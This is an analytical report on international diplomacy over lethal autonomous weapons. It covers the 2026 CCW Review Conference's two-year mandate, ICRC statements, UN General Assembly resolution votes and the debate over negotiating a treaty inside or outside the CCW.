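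Article 8 is less helpful on how states adopt a protocol once they have negotiated it. It says that they adopt additional protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", which they adopted by consensus in 1980. Opponents could argue that a new protocol needs consensus too. Supporters could reply that the conference may set its own rules, and the two sides would probably have to settle that dispute before they discussed any weapon.

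At the Review Conference, the veto came from procedure and long practice. Some governments had considered the alternative of calling a conference over Russia's objection. Panama told the preparatory committee that it would be "interesting to explore Article 8", and pointed to a working paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore that mentioned it. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) advised governments that they had a "procedural option" if they could not agree on a mandate by consensus. The majority nevertheless kept looking for wording that Russia would accept. A conference called over Russia's objection would have kept the work within the CCW but put the participation of the major military powers at risk.

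Five years earlier, the Sixth Review Conference had also ended without an agreement on regulating autonomous weapons, notably after opposition from Russia and the United States, as Amnesty International UK's *Geneva* recorded at the time.

### The mandate the parties adopted

The conference closed before dawn on 21 November. The parties had extended the talks for two years, aiming to develop new rules by 2028, and left the legal form of those rules open.

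The new mandate goes further than the one from 2023, when governments told the GGE to formulate a "set of elements of an instrument". They have now told it to elaborate the instrument itself. A mandate to "elaborate" can lead to a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, sponsored by Russia, that set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced one. But that resolution named a convention as the goal, while the CCW mandate names only "an instrument".

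The CCW parties have also reached a binding result from an open mandate before. In December 2002 they told an expert group to negotiate "an instrument" on explosive remnants of war, such as unexploded shells, and in November 2003 they adopted the binding Protocol V. (The Guardian's statement that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons for 30 years is true only if Protocol V is excluded because it deals mainly with clearing up after a war.) A binding protocol on autonomous weapons therefore remains possible under the 2026 mandate, but Russia would have to change its position, because the mandate repeats the requirement of consensus. Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States can each still veto any move towards binding rules in the CCW.

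### How the ICRC and others judged it

The ICRC (2026) said it "regrets" that the conference failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a legally binding instrument. It published the statement on 20 November and revised it the next day, under a title that renewed its urgent call for binding rules and included the phrase "failure to launch negotiations". The mandate is neither clear nor immediate, since it leaves the legal form uncertain and allows two years of work without requiring anyone to negotiate a treaty.

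Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, called the result a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament. He told reporters that diplomacy "can still deliver concrete results" in a deeply divided world. The Swiss foreign ministry, in a press release that Ziegler quotes, described a mandate "to begin drafting an instrument" and a "significant step forward". That description is fair but omits that the instrument may be non-binding. Thöni had spent the night trying to keep the conference from ending without a result, and he succeeded in that.

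Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, urged states to start work immediately on regulating autonomous weapons, according to KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called the outcome an "empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

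## Does the ICRC want the rules made in the CCW or in the General Assembly?

In 2026 the ICRC wanted governments to negotiate the rules in the CCW and the UN General Assembly to press them to start, though it has not treated the CCW as the only acceptable place for a treaty. Since the November conference it has kept asking for binding rules, but there is no clear public sign that it has endorsed another route.

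### What each forum can do

The CCW's main advantage is that the major military powers belong to it, although each can block a decision. In den Bosch argued in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing to UN members in New York in May 2025, that it was better to take extra time and get "everybody on board" than to accept a quick fix with little support among militarily significant states.

The General Assembly includes all 193 UN members, about a third of which have not joined the CCW. In den Bosch told those countries they were welcome to observe the Geneva talks, but the dispute in November showed that their access depends on the parties' consent. They can vote in the Assembly, where no country has a veto. The First Committee votes on disarmament resolutions each autumn, and the full Assembly votes on them again, usually in December.

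The Assembly's disarmament resolutions are recommendations, so even a country that votes for one has no legal duty to follow it. But the Assembly can convene a conference to negotiate a treaty, or adopt a finished treaty and open it for signature. A majority could therefore create a treaty over Russia's objection, though the treaty, like a CCW protocol, would bind only the states that joined it.

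A treaty made in the General Assembly could also have a wider scope, regulating the police as well as armed forces. In den Bosch acknowledged that the GGE had a narrow mandate and few meeting days, and that the New York consultations raised topics the GGE did not discuss in detail or at all.

### How the Assembly got around a veto in 2013

The Arms Trade Treaty, which sets standards for international sales of conventional weapons, is the best-known case of supporters turning to an Assembly vote after consensus was blocked. The Assembly had convened a conference to complete the treaty by consensus, but Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final text on 28 March 2013. Supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The treaty entered into force in December 2014.

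This worked quickly because the treaty was already written. Governments that want rules on autonomous weapons have only the GGE's incomplete set of elements, so the Assembly would have to organise negotiations before it had a text to adopt.

Opposition is also stronger this time. The United States voted for the Arms Trade Treaty, and Russia, China and India abstained, but both the United States and Russia resist binding rules on autonomous weapons. Even in 2013, winning the vote did not bring in the largest arms exporters. China joined in 2020, but Russia has stayed out, and the United States signed the treaty without ratifying it.

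### What the ICRC asked of each

Spoljaric spoke to the Assembly's informal consultations on 12 May 2025. In *Preserving human control over the use of force* (2025), she thanked the GGE's Chair and said the rolling text was taking shape as "a sound basis for negotiations". She also gave a reason for involving countries outside the CCW: autonomous weapons would affect all humanity, so all states had a responsibility to act. One of the questions she raised with the delegates was the risk of using these weapons for law enforcement.

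She ended by asking governments to consider how to move towards negotiations "in the United Nations, in the CCW, and in other settings". She did not rank these options, and "other settings" could include an independent conference.

A year later the ICRC was more specific about each forum's role. Its June 2026 advocacy paper, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, asked states to reaffirm "the urgency of beginning negotiations", including through a resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee, and to launch the negotiations at the CCW Review Conference.

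The paper's historical examples come from both inside and outside the CCW. It credits the convention with banning blinding lasers before their use became widespread, and argues that states can do the same for autonomous weapons. The comparison is somewhat optimistic, since armies had not come to rely on blinding lasers when states banned them in 1995, while the paper says autonomous weapons are already spreading fast. It also cites the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which states negotiated outside the CCW.

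In their August appeal, Guterres and Spoljaric credited both the Assembly and the GGE with "important groundwork". They called the Review Conference the "clearest path available", which puts the CCW first without ruling out other paths.

At the preparatory committee in September, the ICRC asked for "a new protocol to the CCW". According to the United Nations transcript, its representative described the GGE's mandate as "finished, concluded, finalised and done" and said the only sensible next step was to create the instrument that would contain the agreed elements.

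The ICRC probably had practical reasons for this preference. The CCW had a draft, the main military powers took part, and its rules gave the ICRC a recognised role in the talks. For military AI more broadly, including systems that are not weapons, the ICRC asks in *We cannot let AI be deployed on battlefield without oversight and regulation* for structured discussions in both the Security Council and the General Assembly. In the same statement, it asks for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

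### The Assembly's resolutions

The Assembly has adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The votes below are in the order for, against and abstaining.

| Year | First Committee | Plenary | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | A report by the UN Secretary-General |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Consultations in New York, open to all states |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Completion of the CCW's set of elements, with a view to negotiations |

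Stop Killer Robots says the 2023 resolution was the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons. According to *Large majority against killer robots* (2023), the report it requested was to cover humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical issues, and the ICRC could contribute its views. The resolution asked the CCW to do little more than continue its work, and identified the GGE as the main place to address the problem.

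Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) notes that the Assembly's 2024 resolution led to the first talks in New York to include all states. Spoljaric addressed these consultations, which supplemented the GGE and left its mandate unchanged.

The General Assembly's 2025 resolution put more pressure on the CCW talks in Geneva. It called on the CCW to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). This call went further than the GGE's own mandate. The plenary adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

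Small changes in the totals mean little, because delegations sometimes miss a vote. The forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* attributes the rise from 161 to 166 in 2024 to yes votes from Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada. Changes in individual countries' positions are more informative. The United States voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions, then joined Russia in voting against the 2025 resolution.

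Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) lists Belarus, North Korea and Russia as the three opponents that year. Abstainers included China, India, Israel, Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania. Human Rights Watch says many of the states it lists were investing heavily in military AI. Ukraine and the five NATO members on the alliance's eastern flank probably also abstained because they do not want rules that would bind them but not Russia.

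In 2026, 163 states voted for the First Committee resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Fewer support a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, and UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) put the number that pushed for treaty negotiations in Geneva in November at around 100. Part of the difference is that many countries that vote in New York are not CCW parties. It is also easier to support a resolution than to confront Russia and the United States over a mandate.

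### The case against a second process

At the preparatory committee in September, several governments warned against moving the subject out of the CCW or dividing it between forums. Russia called the CCW, where it could prevent a treaty, the best possible platform and said discussions elsewhere would be "counterproductive".

South Africa warned that "fragmenting discussions across multiple forums" risked deepening divisions at a time when states needed more coherence. This warning is harder to dismiss because South Africa wanted a clear negotiating mandate. South Korea wanted all major states in a single process. India said states must avoid creating "parallel mandates or parallel set of rules".

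Two treaties might, for example, define an autonomous weapon differently. The GGE took years to agree on its characterisation, and negotiators outside the CCW could reopen it. The same drone might then be covered by one treaty but not the other, and allied armies might have different obligations in a joint operation. But states have managed such overlap before. A CCW protocol and the Mine Ban Treaty both regulate landmines, and a state that belongs to both has to follow the stricter rule.

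Singapore shared the hope for binding rules, which many consider the "gold standard", but said a premature treaty would not meet that standard. It said the treaty would "hardly be considered effective" if the states with significant capabilities in these weapons stayed out.

There is good evidence for this concern. In 2017 an Assembly conference adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. More recently, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the Mine Ban Treaty because of the threat from Russia, which never joined. Their departure suggests that a ban can also lose members when a dangerous neighbour stays outside it.

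Singapore's argument is weaker on proliferation. A treaty without the leading producers could still stop its members from buying, making or hosting the weapons, which would shrink the market. It would do much less to change how Russia or the United States fights, and their use of autonomous weapons might do the most harm.

### The case for going elsewhere

Critics of the CCW reply that waiting for every military power lets each of them control the outcome. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, quotes Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, on how far that control extended at the November conference. Rauf traced Russia's dispute over observers to the European Union's speaking rights. He said the conference worked informally all week and ended without formally adopting its agenda or rules of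 procedure.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Tegmark blamed the consensus principle and urged frustrated states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard". He seems to mean the General Assembly, though he did not set out a procedure.

Stop Killer Robots had prepared for this possibility in August, when it told governments that the choice of forum was "less important than starting the process itself". By its count, 66 CCW parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, one more than the majority needed to call a conference under Article 8, which would keep the negotiations within the convention. But they had said so before the deletions of September.

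Another model is the Oslo Process, the Norwegian-led talks that produced the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Rauf thinks the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to leave the CCW if it stays blocked. He thinks whether they start a similar process depends on what the CCW achieves in 2027 and 2028, and on their political will.

### The ICRC since November

The ICRC's public response to the conference was more restrained than the Future of Life Institute's. After the conference failed to start negotiations, the institute told states to pursue them elsewhere, but the summary of the ICRC's statement does not suggest another venue. Weeks before the conference, the two organisations and six governments were among the sponsors of a forum in New York where, according to the institute, ministers and UN officials called on states to begin negotiations at the Review Conference.

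On 24 November, Spoljaric addressed a high-level UN Security Council debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. The ICRC published her speech under a title saying that no weapon, technology or method of war should put hostilities beyond human control. The title does not mention a forum for making the rules. UN News reported that Guterres told the same debate that "killer robots must have no place in our future".

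Spoljaric's appearance at the Security Council let her put her case directly to Russia and the United States, the two governments that had most resisted a treaty. It was not in itself a move towards negotiating the rules outside the CCW, since either government could veto a proposal in the Council, just as either could block consensus in Geneva.

The ICRC has backed treaties negotiated outside the CCW before. It supported the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions after the convention's parties had failed to agree on either. If the new talks stall, it could do the same for autonomous weapons without contradicting what Spoljaric said in New York in 2025.
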